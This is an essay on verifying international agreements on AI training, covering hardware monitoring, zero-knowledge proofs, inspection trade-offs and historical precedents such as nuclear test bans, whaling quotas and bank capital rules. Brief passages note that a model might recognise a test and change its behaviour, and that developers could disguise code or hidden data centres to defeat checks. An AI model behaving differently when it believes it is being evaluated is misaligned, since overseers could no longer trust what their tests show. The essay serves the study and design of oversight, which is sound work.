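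To check a segment of training, inspectors also need the weights it started from. A model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing the weights from 100 steps takes about 81 terabytes. That is manageable, but a full run can have many more steps, so a developer would probably save the weights only occasionally and recreate those in between when inspectors asked for them.

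Amodo is building a pilot system with network taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has separate projects on tap design, fingerprinting data in transit and power analysis. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team there controls the test plan, tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Baker and colleagues expect that, until much more of this testing has been done, a determined state could get around the technical layers, so these results should be more useful than another design paper.

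A related proposal would monitor the data centre's boundary. Taps would fingerprint all data entering or leaving, and a gateway device would remove other ways of sending information out. Undeclared work could still take place inside, but its results would be hard to get out. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap by AI companies' standards. No published trial has shown whether the equipment could withstand a state's attempts to defeat it.

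### Proving how a model was trained

Recomputation confirms that the developer did what it declared. To enforce a safety standard, inspectors must also learn something about the data and code, preferably without taking copies of either.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way for outsiders to check pre-training. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's design, the training data and the starting weights. At every step of the run, the chips fingerprint selected intermediate results, while network taps fingerprint the messages between servers. An auditor can then pick a step and challenge the developer to prove that it followed the declared procedure.

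The developer reruns the step and feeds the results to a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the results match the earlier fingerprints and that a random sample of the calculations follows from the declared design. The auditor never sees the weights, the data or the design. The same system could prove claims throughout the run, such as that the total FLOP has stayed below a limit or that the data has passed through an agreed filter.

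Earlier estimates put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 500,000 times, which would make them useless for a large run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add only 2 to 10 percent to the developer's costs, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Producing the proofs would cost extra. Most of the saving comes from checking samples instead of proving every operation. The team expects a working proof of concept in about 36 months, but the design still has thirteen unsolved problems, and nobody has measured its overhead at frontier scale.

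The design also leaves out reinforcement learning. This is what matters most in the example of the two imaginary companies, because the agent's risky features came from the fifth of its FLOP that its developer used for reinforcement learning. An inspector could use the design to confirm that both companies had pre-trained their models as declared and still not know which model was the agent. The design does not yet cover runs spread over several data centres or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include several leading open models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe they can add each of these later without a redesign.

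Functions built into the chips might give the most detailed view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while the chip works on it and produces a signed statement of which code is running. Recent Nvidia chips already have versions of both. But China would have to trust an American company's chip to produce accurate reports on an American laboratory, and Baker and colleagues list suppliers that one side doesn't trust among the severe security problems with these functions.

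A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put a separate processor beside the AI chip in a case designed to resist tampering. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip could connect to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think custom chips good enough for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators. The estimates may differ partly because the longer one includes manufacturing, certification and installation across whole clusters, and partly because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are promoting a competing design.

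### What a program can look for

If inspectors can be sure they have the real code and data, some safety rules become fairly easy to enforce. For example, if a rule bans scoring a model's written reasoning, an agreed program in the sealed facility could read the scoring code and report whether the grader ever received that reasoning. It could also report whether the agent passed information from one step to the next as words or as strings of numbers.

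A rule that training tasks must be "narrow" would be much harder for the program to check. The program could count the tasks that used a web browser, but someone would have to decide how many were too many. Developers might also disguise code and data so that the program classifies them as harmless. Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved research problems.

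They also warn that perfect verification can enforce the wrong rule, because a model can stay below a verified limit and still be dangerous.

Inspectors can confirm that a test result is authentic by comparing fingerprints of the weights taken at the end of training, during the test and from the model in use. If all three match, the developer has not swapped in a better-behaved model for the test. The test could run on chips with confidential computing, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, existing chips may not be secure enough for this if a well-resourced state tries to break them.

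Authentic results can still mislead inspectors if the agent recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Matching fingerprints would confirm only which model was tested.

### What people can report

Someone who helped build the agent could tell inspectors things that no sensor could detect, for example that managers had chosen unreadable reasoning partly to avoid questions. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can help with every check in the table, and they need no new technology.

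A large violation is hard to keep quiet because many people know about it and any of them might report it. If 200 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If only 20 people know, the chance is 18 percent. But a government that wanted to cheat would pick loyal people and watch them closely, so their decisions would be far from independent. Fewer people may need to know as AI does more of the work of training new models.

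Interviewers could look for contradictions between several engineers' accounts. Better lie detectors might help, although Baker and colleagues point out that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can investigate without permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence with a third country.

Each of these methods is weak alone, but combining them makes detection much more likely. If four methods each had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 94 percent of the time. That would satisfy even the government in the earlier example that needed detection to succeed more than seven times in eight. The methods are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Taps, sensors and recomputation all depend on knowing where the chips are, so a large enough hidden data centre could defeat all three.

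### What exists in December 2026

Research has become much more organised since the three reports. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May of more than 100 researchers and engineers working on ways to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems. But most of the technical methods have only been designed, tested in a laboratory or tried in a small pilot.

| Method | Stage reached | What it still needs |
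|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Usable now | Access to sites, and ways to find unrecorded chips |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Usable now | Evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Security features in chips | Some versions in commercial use | Chips that both sides trust |
| Power sensors | Small trial | Trials on whole data centres |
| Memory wipes | First trial, about 24 hours a rack | More speed, and a way to reach all storage |
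| Network taps and recomputation | Pilot on one rack under construction | Reproducible training, and tests against skilled attackers |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Open-source prototype | Lower cost |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Design, with a proof of concept about three years away | Coverage of reinforcement learning and other common methods |

Chinese and Western researchers have begun working together on these methods. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) divides them into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews fit best under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and taps and chip features under infrastructure. Recomputation needs both infrastructure to record the work and a way to prove that the record is correct. The paper describes the three approaches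 as complementary and varying in maturity.

Shih and colleagues also examine how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. Examples are "the grader never received the model's reasoning" and "this run used less than 10²⁴ FLOP". A treaty built from claims like these would be easier to verify than one that required inspectors to judge whether a run was safe, but negotiators would first have to agree on which claims mattered for safety.

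A treaty signed now would have to rely on the crudest methods. A pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. An idle data centre is much easier to check than a busy one. Better tools would allow data centres to reopen, first to run existing models and later to train new ones.

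Harack and colleagues allow five years for verifying data-centre rules, but they assume a serious effort, and today's small pilots and projects by a few dozen researchers do not yet amount to one. The CHARTS estimate for negotiating an agreement was about four years. If governments paid for the engineering during the negotiations, the tools for counting FLOP and checking declared runs might be ready around when they were needed. Checks on reinforcement learning would probably come later. Until then, licensing the proof-writing model under a treaty would require trusting much of what its developer said about it.

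## How much inspection and how much doubt will states accept?

Even if engineers finish the tools for checking training runs, governments may refuse to allow their use. A country that keeps every term of a treaty can still have good reasons to turn inspectors away, because inspectors will also see things they didn't come to check.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the security risk of inspections explains much of the world's failure to limit weapons. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer a deal, and a government can prove its compliance by opening its bases. But an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

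### Too little inspection and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The first country keeps a deal only if inspectors are likely enough to catch it cheating. The second keeps the deal only if inspections haven't taught it so much that it would rather attack, or start an arms race with an advantage. If the second country's spies and satellites can't do the job alone, a deal is possible only when

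least inspection that deters cheating ≤ most inspection that is safe to allow

A deal needs more inspection if a country could arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming. States will accept less inspection if the inspected sites hold other secrets. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch everything.

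The payoffs from the two-country example give a rough numerical version. Complying was worth 3 and cheating was worth 4 − 2*d*, where *d* is the chance of detection, so *d* had to be at least one half. Now suppose the inspecting country gets 3 from keeping the deal and 2 + *s* × *d* from breaking it, where *s* is the value of the secrets that come with perfect detection. It keeps the deal only if *d* is no more than 1/*s*. The two sides therefore need

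1/2 ≤ *d* ≤ 1/*s*

If *s* is 1.25, a deal is possible with any chance of detection between 50 and 80 percent. If *s* is 2.5, inspections become too revealing at a 40 percent chance of detection, which is too low to deter anyone, so no deal is possible.

Iraq in the 1990s seems to have been in the second position. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but to prove this it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security to inspectors. The United States was supporting plots against him, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents on inspection teams. Saddam obstructed the visits that threatened him most. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

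Governments also resist inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because it didn't want France to find out that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could count because shipyards built them in the open over several years. Like Britain, a government today might refuse to let inspectors count its working chips because it has fewer than its rivals believe.

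The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. Under the final arrangement, a sensor outside a missile factory showed whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing technical details of the others. A sealed facility that reports only "match" or "mismatch" about a training run would work on the same principle.

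### What inspectors would learn from a training run

For AI, the checks that sort runs most finely are also the most revealing.

| What inspectors check | What it tells them about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | Whether the run was below the limit | Roughly how much computing power the developer can use at once |
| Chip use and network traffic | Whether another run was going on | How fast the country can mobilise its chips, and which sites do military work |
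| Training code | Whether the developer used approved methods | The developer's most valuable trade secrets |
| Training data and tasks | Which abilities the developer was aiming for | Military and intelligence uses |

The proof-writing company could report its FLOP total without revealing much. To show that its model was narrow, it would have to let inspectors examine its tasks and scoring code, which a rival could copy. If the company also worked for an intelligence agency, its government might forbid the inspection.

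Licensing could make up for some of this by letting states keep more of AI's benefits. If that raised the value of complying from 3 to 3.5, as in the earlier example, a 25 percent chance of detection would deter cheating, and the safe maximum would rise to 1.5/*s*. With an *s* of 4, the acceptable range would run from 25 to 37.5 percent. With an *s* above 6, there would be no acceptable range. A halt with simple checks and an *s* of 1 would work with any chance of detection from 50 percent up. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that finer sorting makes agreement less likely only if the extra exposure outweighs the extra benefit. The exposure probably does outweigh the benefit today, since the tools that might examine reinforcement learning without revealing it don't exist yet.

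Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have taken a cruder approach by banning the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military, and checking the ban from outside. Nobody would have had to decide which lorries were for the army, but every economy would have lost its lorries. MIRI's halt would similarly give up some harmless AI training to make the agreement easier to check.

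The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that it is a mistake to count and cap it like a class of weapons. This objection is strongest against treaties that sort AI by use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception* that most technology has both civilian and military applications, and states don't want to give up the civilian ones. But a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power, so it is easier to find than most dual-use activity, even if it is hard to interpret.

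Countries could reduce the risk of exposing secrets to inspectors by keeping frontier training away from military computers. They could also use a third party that reported only whether each side was complying, though both sides would have to trust it not to leak. Publishing all research would go further, since nobody can steal a published method, but governments would have to give up in advance the secrets they feared losing to inspectors.

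### When better analysis helps the spy as well

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to training runs. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large run in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor it. The agreement would be meant to give each side warning of what the other was doing, and it would not cap anything.

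Even this could cause problems, because AI can extract more information from the same data. A system that detects an undeclared training run from records of chip use could also combine those records with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements to estimate when a rival's next model would be ready. A state that received the records could also store them and analyse them again a few years later with better systems. A cautious government therefore has to consider what its data might reveal in future, which nobody can know.

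Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying provides less data, so the other side has more doubt about its compliance. The treaty's opponents on that side cite the doubt to demand stricter inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis can therefore make agreement harder even as it makes cheating easier to detect.

It could also have the opposite effect. Inspectors with better analysis might need less data to reach the same confidence, and satellite data might make some visits unnecessary. In the numerical example, *s* could go up or down, and Daley has no measurements to show which. His argument gives governments a reason to test this before they negotiate. He suggests joint trials that measure what each monitoring system leaks as well as what it detects, and he wants the inspected country to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed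 on. He admits that nobody knows whether such protections would work against a state.

The agreement he describes also depends on both countries wanting warning of a lead in AI. If one of them expects such a lead to become permanent, it has little reason to let its rival see the lead coming, though a country that is behind would welcome the warning.

### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments can reduce doubt, but governments still have to decide how much to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963, so they did not reach a complete ban on nuclear tests.

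Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. Within a few weeks in early 1963, the United States lowered its number from between 10 and 12 visits to 10, and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded more than three as spying.

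Some of the disagreement over the number of inspections came from a conversation without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, says Soviet diplomats left talks with the American negotiator Arthur Dean believing that he would accept two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy in December 1962 to accept that number, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. Ten private meetings in January did not settle the matter. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records one of these meetings, at which a Soviet envoy argued that the American numbers had no foundation, since Washington had just halved them.

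The envoy had a point. Suppose there were 70 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random. If one was a secret test, three visits would have a 4 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 10 percent chance. If ten were, the chances of finding at least one would be 37 and 68 percent. Seismologists can't say whether seven visits are enough, because that depends on how many secret tests a government can tolerate.

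In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that the negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspections. After only twelve days of talks, they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The treaty reduced radioactive pollution, but underground testing increased, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests in August 1963, the month they signed the treaty.

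Governments negotiating an AI treaty might likewise agree to limit pre-training, which they can measure in FLOP, and leave out reinforcement learning because checking it would reveal too much. Developers would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan feared they would under a ceiling on perplexity. Moving nuclear tests underground at least kept most of the fallout out of the air, but a shift to reinforcement learning may have no similar benefit.

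### A line at 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is the closest precedent for a treaty that allows smaller training runs and forbids larger ones. It let the United States and the Soviet Union keep testing nuclear weapons underground, but only up to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

Verification had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons as the limit on underground nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could reply, his secretary of state raised it to 150, because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits, and the highest interfered least with American weapons plans.

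The limit also took effect nearly two years after the signing, and both sides used the delay to run large tests. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that large tests just before the deadline had provided the data for the next generation of warheads. A FLOP limit with a similar delay would give companies a strong incentive to finish their largest runs before the limit applied.

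Bomb designers can't predict a yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American negotiating team, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the negotiators completed the treaty in five weeks.

### How rock turned into an accusation

The argument over compliance went on for more than a decade. American seismologists measured the waves from a Soviet test, gave them a magnitude and converted the magnitude into kilotons. For large tests in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give this formula:

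log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

The scale is logarithmic, so small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield. An error of 0.2 in magnitude multiplies the yield estimate by 10^0.25, or about 1.8.

The formula did not suit Soviet tests. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of an explosion's energy, whereas the colder rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produced a higher magnitude there. American scientists had seen this effect at home. An 80-kiloton test in Alaska in 1965 came out as 300 kilotons by the Nevada formula. To correct for it, they had to subtract something from each Soviet magnitude, and in 1977 the government settled on 0.2. Evernden and Marsh thought that the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the choice makes this difference:

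| Correction | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 473 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 266 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

With the smaller correction, a Soviet test exactly at the limit looked like a serious breach. The official panel had chosen that correction to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, but it made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

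The critics had some evidence. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* said that Soviet yields nearly doubled within a year of Washington lowering its yield estimates. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh put the largest tests in Kazakhstan at around 175 kilotons on average, though they thought other small errors could explain the excess. Ifft writes that, as far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviets exceeded the limit.

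Officials also exaggerated how much the remaining doubt mattered. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, and Defense Department witnesses warned Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But random errors can make a test look larger as well as smaller. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that a 300-kiloton test had about one chance in 40 of registering at 150 or less. The chance of two such tests both doing so was about one in 1,600, so a country could not rely on luck to hide its violations. Combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement would also have reduced the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5.

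The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of past tests and details of the local rock, which would have let seismologists calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators would not ratify because they doubted the measurements. The two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988, twelve years after they began observing the limit. They carried out about 500 underground tests in the 14 years before ratification.

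In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's explosions on site, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans favoured a method that measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole. In Nevada this method gave 155 to 163 kilotons for an American bomb, apparently over the limit, while distant Soviet seismometers gave 140. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the limit. Both sides were satisfied with the experiments, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. Soviet inspectors then monitored two American tests, but the Americans had no further Soviet tests to monitor because the Soviet Union had stopped testing.

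Van der Vink and Paine think the technical dispute was mostly a cover for officials who wanted to keep testing and feared that a working limit would lead to a complete ban. They quote a former Pentagon official who said that some in government liked the cable method because it was useless for finding secret tests. Supporters of a complete ban also disliked the treaty, because it gave governments a smaller problem to argue about. Advocates of halting AI might have the same complaint about a limit that let large runs continue.

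### Why a training run is harder to grade than an explosion

The 150-kiloton limit restrained both countries. Multi-megaton underground tests ended, and any breaches seem to have exceeded the limit by tens of kilotons, not thousands. A threshold can therefore work despite imprecise measurement when a small breach does little harm. Presidents Nixon and Ford accepted the factor-of-two uncertainty for roughly this reason.

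A FLOP limit could work the same way. A run 10 percent over the limit would be a breach but probably not a disaster, and governments could agree in advance to forgive a few such breaches. But they should exchange calibration data before signing and choose a limit low enough that errors near it don't matter.

Estimating a model's ability from the FLOP used to train it would be harder than estimating a nuclear test's yield from its seismic magnitude. The yield estimate depends on the rock around the test. Similarly, the ability that a given amount of computing produces depends on the developer's algorithms, which companies keep secret and which change over time. The superpowers argued for years about a factor of roughly two in yield. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as MIRI's drafters assume, they improve by a factor of two in less than eight months.

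Riskiness is even less like yield. A kiloton means the same in Nevada and Kazakhstan, and seismologists could check their methods against explosions of known size, but no government has a training run of known riskiness to compare with a new one. An explosion's yield is fixed once it is over, whereas a developer can make a finished model more dangerous by fine-tuning it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem seismologists don't have. Two governments argued for a decade over yield, so they would probably argue for longer over whether the general agent was 20 percent riskier than the proof-writer.

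Negotiators in the 1970s found a way to avoid judging whether a nuclear explosion was peaceful. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to dig canals and put out oil-well fires, and inspectors could not reliably tell whether such an explosion was also a weapons test. The two governments therefore agreed to treat any explosion at a declared test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. Ifft credits this rule with removing the impossible question of intent.

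An AI treaty could likewise classify runs by where they take place, with some declared sites for medical models and others for general ones. The nuclear rule worked because the same limit of 150 kilotons per explosion applied in both kinds of location, so neither country gained much by mislabeling an explosion. If medical sites had a higher FLOP limit, developers would have a reason to train general agents there, and inspectors would again have to determine what each run was for.

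## Have earlier regimes that graded risks kept to their purpose?

The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests required measuring only the size of an explosion, but a body that sorted training runs by risk would have to put very different things on one scale. Regulators of whaling, banking, nuclear power and ozone-damaging chemicals have all tried this, leaving decades of evidence about how industries respond.

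### One blue whale or six sei whales

For a quarter of a century after the Second World War, governments capped whaling in the Antarctic with a single yearly total of "blue whale units":

1 unit = 1 blue whale = 2 fin whales = 2.5 humpback whales = 6 sei whales

The limit for the 1946–47 season was 16,000 units, so fleets could kill 16,000 blue whales, 32,000 fin whales, 96,000 sei whales or an equivalent mixture.

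In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, the fisheries scientist Sidney Holt traces the unit to the whaling companies. In 1930–31 they produced far more whale oil than they could sell, so they agreed on quotas to hold up the price. They estimated that a blue whale gave about 110 barrels and worked out how many smaller whales would give the same amount. The unit therefore measured oil. Governments kept it when they signed a whale conservation convention in 1946, although it took no account of how many of each species were left.

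A crew could fill a unit with one blue whale but needed six sei whales to do the same, so crews hunted blue whales first, then fin whales, then sei whales. John Gulland was one of four scientists who studied the Antarctic stocks for the International Whaling Commission, the body set up under the convention. His article *The Plight of the Whales* reports that whalers killed nearly 30,000 blue whales in one season in the early 1930s and barely a hundred in a season three decades later. They killed about 25,000 fin whales a season until 1962, but only 13,853 soon afterwards. According to a note printed after the article, they then turned to sei whales and killed some 20,000 in 1964–65, about a third of the Antarctic stock.

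A treaty that gave each country a yearly allowance of FLOP would leave developers a similar choice. They would use it on the most profitable runs, which might be runs for general agents, and the recorded total would be the same whichever runs they chose.

The limit was also too high. One of the men who had settled on 16,000 units later admitted it was "just a bit too much". Gulland thought the excess for fin whales was perhaps no more than 10 percent, but a shrinking stock produces fewer young, so the decline speeds up. Suppose a stock of 200,000 whales can replace at most 10,000 a year and whalers take 11,000. In a standard model of population growth, the stock takes about 64 years to fall by half and only 16 more to disappear.

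Experts disagree about how much the unit was to blame for the damage. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, a history of illegal Soviet whaling, call the unit one of the commission's more disastrous decisions. Ray Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, emphasises the high catch limit and the race it started between fleets. The convention barred the commission from dividing the total between countries, so every fleet tried to catch as much as possible before the season closed. *Management of International Whaling and North Pacific Fur Seals* also blames that rule, and contrasts it with an agreement that divided the fur seal catch among four countries.

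Blue whales were already scarce by 1937–38, before governments adopted the unit, so it cannot explain their whole decline, but it made the decline hard to stop. With separate limits for each species, the commission could have gradually cut the blue whale catch while letting fleets hunt other whales. Under the single total, it could still ban hunting a species, but Holt notes that it usually did so only when the species was close to extermination. It did not protect blue whales in most of the Antarctic until 1963.

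The commission's scientists recommended lower limits for years. Changing the rules took a three-quarters majority, and any government could exempt itself from a change by objecting within 90 days. At the 1964 meeting the scientists' findings were almost undisputed, and every country without an Antarctic fleet voted for a drastic cut. The four countries with fleets refused, saying their whaling industries were in too poor a state to afford it. The commission began discussing separate limits for each species in 1956 and introduced them in the Antarctic in 1972, by which time, in Holt's words, "there were hardly any 'BWUs' left in the ocean".

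### False reports and late observers

Every factory ship had to carry at least two inspectors, but the ship's own government chose and paid them. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them, about a third. In the Antarctic, the fleets reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but actually killed 48,721.

Soviet planners set high production targets for whaling fleets and often raised them to match the previous year's catch. Crews that met the target earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salary. In 1966, 73 percent of one fleet's catch broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later, inspectors on that fleet tried to punish captains for killing undersized whales, but officials in Moscow told the inspectors to work with the captains to fulfil the plan.

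The false reports also led the commission to change a rule in the wrong direction. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported many of them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift hunting towards females. But whalers had already severely depleted the females. The commission was trying to protect whales and had not been captured or bribed, but false data led it to work against its purpose. An AI treaty body could make the same mistake if developers misreported which training methods had led to incidents.

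Other whaling countries suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Two fleets were enough to catch its agreed share of Antarctic whales, yet it increased its fleets there from two to four. The commission's scientists found the Soviet figures so odd that they ignored most of them. A Soviet captain told Holt not to waste too much time on the data. But Norway made no formal accusation, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would leave the agreement. AI inspectors could likewise notice that a country had far more chips than its declared work required, and their governments could decide to say nothing.

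Norway first proposed international whaling observers in 1954, but none sailed until 1972. The Soviet Union said at various times that observers would be pointless until every whaling country had rejoined the convention, that its own observers must come from communist countries, and that governments must first renegotiate their shares of the catch. It had good reason to delay, because observers could have exposed its illegal whaling. A speaker at a Soviet meeting in 1961 said that 60 percent of the whales killed by the country's Antarctic fleets were taken illegally.

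Under the scheme that finally emerged, Japanese observers sailed on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ones. The Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan at the time, and some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and kept quiet. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes a Soviet crewman who threw a birthday party for his absent wife in 1972 to distract an observer while others cut up an illegally killed blue whale. The observer either didn't notice the whale or chose to ignore it.

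Still, large-scale illegal Soviet whaling ended once observers were on board, though they came too late to save most of the whales. Some false reporting continued, but inspection by a country with a conflict of interest was much better than inspection by the whalers' own government.

### Banks that graded their own loans

Bank regulators tried both fixed grades and detailed risk estimates. The Basel accords are international standards for how much capital a bank must have. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The first accord, in 1988, counted an ordinary company loan in full, a mortgage at half, and a loan to most rich countries' governments at zero. The bank needed capital worth 8 percent of the weighted total, so a company loan of €1 million required €80,000 of capital.

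These weights were crude. A loan to a solid manufacturer counted the same as one to a struggling shop, so a bank could earn more interest from the riskier borrower without needing more capital. The second accord, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks with approved models estimate how likely each borrower was to default, and a formula turned the estimate into a weight.

This gave banks a reason to make low estimates of the chance of default. For a typical company loan, the formula gives a weight of about 92 percent if the chance of default within a year is 1 percent, and 115 percent if it is 2 percent. On a loan of €1 million, a bank that reports 1 percent when the true figure is 2 percent needs about €74,000 of capital instead of €92,000, a fifth less.

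Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used records of individual German loans to study how banks behaved. Banks adopted the new system in stages, so the economists could compare loans graded by the banks' models with loans still under fixed weights. They could also compare the models' estimates with what borrowers later did.

In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual default rate. A 2014 version, also called *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that loans made under the model-based system were on average graded as safer than other loans, with significantly lower risk weights, but had higher default and loss rates.

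The financial crisis began soon after Germany changed its rules, so even a model built in good faith on data from calmer years might have underestimated risk. But two findings suggest that honest error does not fully explain the underreporting. Banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. They also charged higher interest on loans made under the new system, as if they knew these loans were riskier than they had reported.

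Large banks gained and small ones lost, because few small banks could afford their own models. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, the three economists concluded that the total credit risk in banks had risen, although the reform was supposed to make banks safer. They argued for simpler and more transparent rules. In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to everything a bank owns, whatever the risk. They say national regulators also want their own banks to be competitive, which makes it hard for countries to agree on strict rules. Governments that licensed training runs would have the same conflict of interest.

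But a leverage ratio brings back the problem the models were meant to solve, because safe and risky loans again need the same capital. Fixed weights can also be badly wrong. European rules let banks treat Greek government bonds as risk-free, and in 2012 private investors had to write off more than half of the bonds' face value.

In 2017 regulators agreed on a compromise. Banks could still use models, but the models could not reduce a bank's weighted total below 72.5 percent of what the fixed weights would give. A separate leverage ratio would also apply. A bank that understated its risks could still hold less capital, but only up to a limit.

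A safety case is like a bank's risk model in that the developer estimates the danger of its own product, knows more than the regulator, and saves money if the estimate is low. Regulators could borrow the idea of a floor from banking, so that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require a minimum amount of inspection and outside testing however reassuring the proof-writing company's safety case was. The floor would limit what a developer could gain by overstating its model's safety, though it would not tell officials whether the model was safe.

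AI regulators would also find it harder to detect wrong estimates. The economists could count defaults among thousands of loans. If a developer estimated a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per run when the true chance was one in 100, ten approved runs would still most likely pass without a catastrophe, and the estimate would seem accurate.

### A regulator that was first too lenient and then too slow

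A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating American civil nuclear power, and it did both for the industry's first two decades. During the 1960s, more and more critics complained that its rules on radiation, reactor safety, the choice of sites and the environment were too weak. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, supporters and opponents of nuclear power came to agree that separate agencies should do the two jobs, and the NRC took over regulation.

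Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the two successor agencies, describe the split. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The one that took over research and development later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split didn't remove the old habits at once. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC. This is unsurprising, since much of the regulatory staff had moved from the old agency to the NRC.

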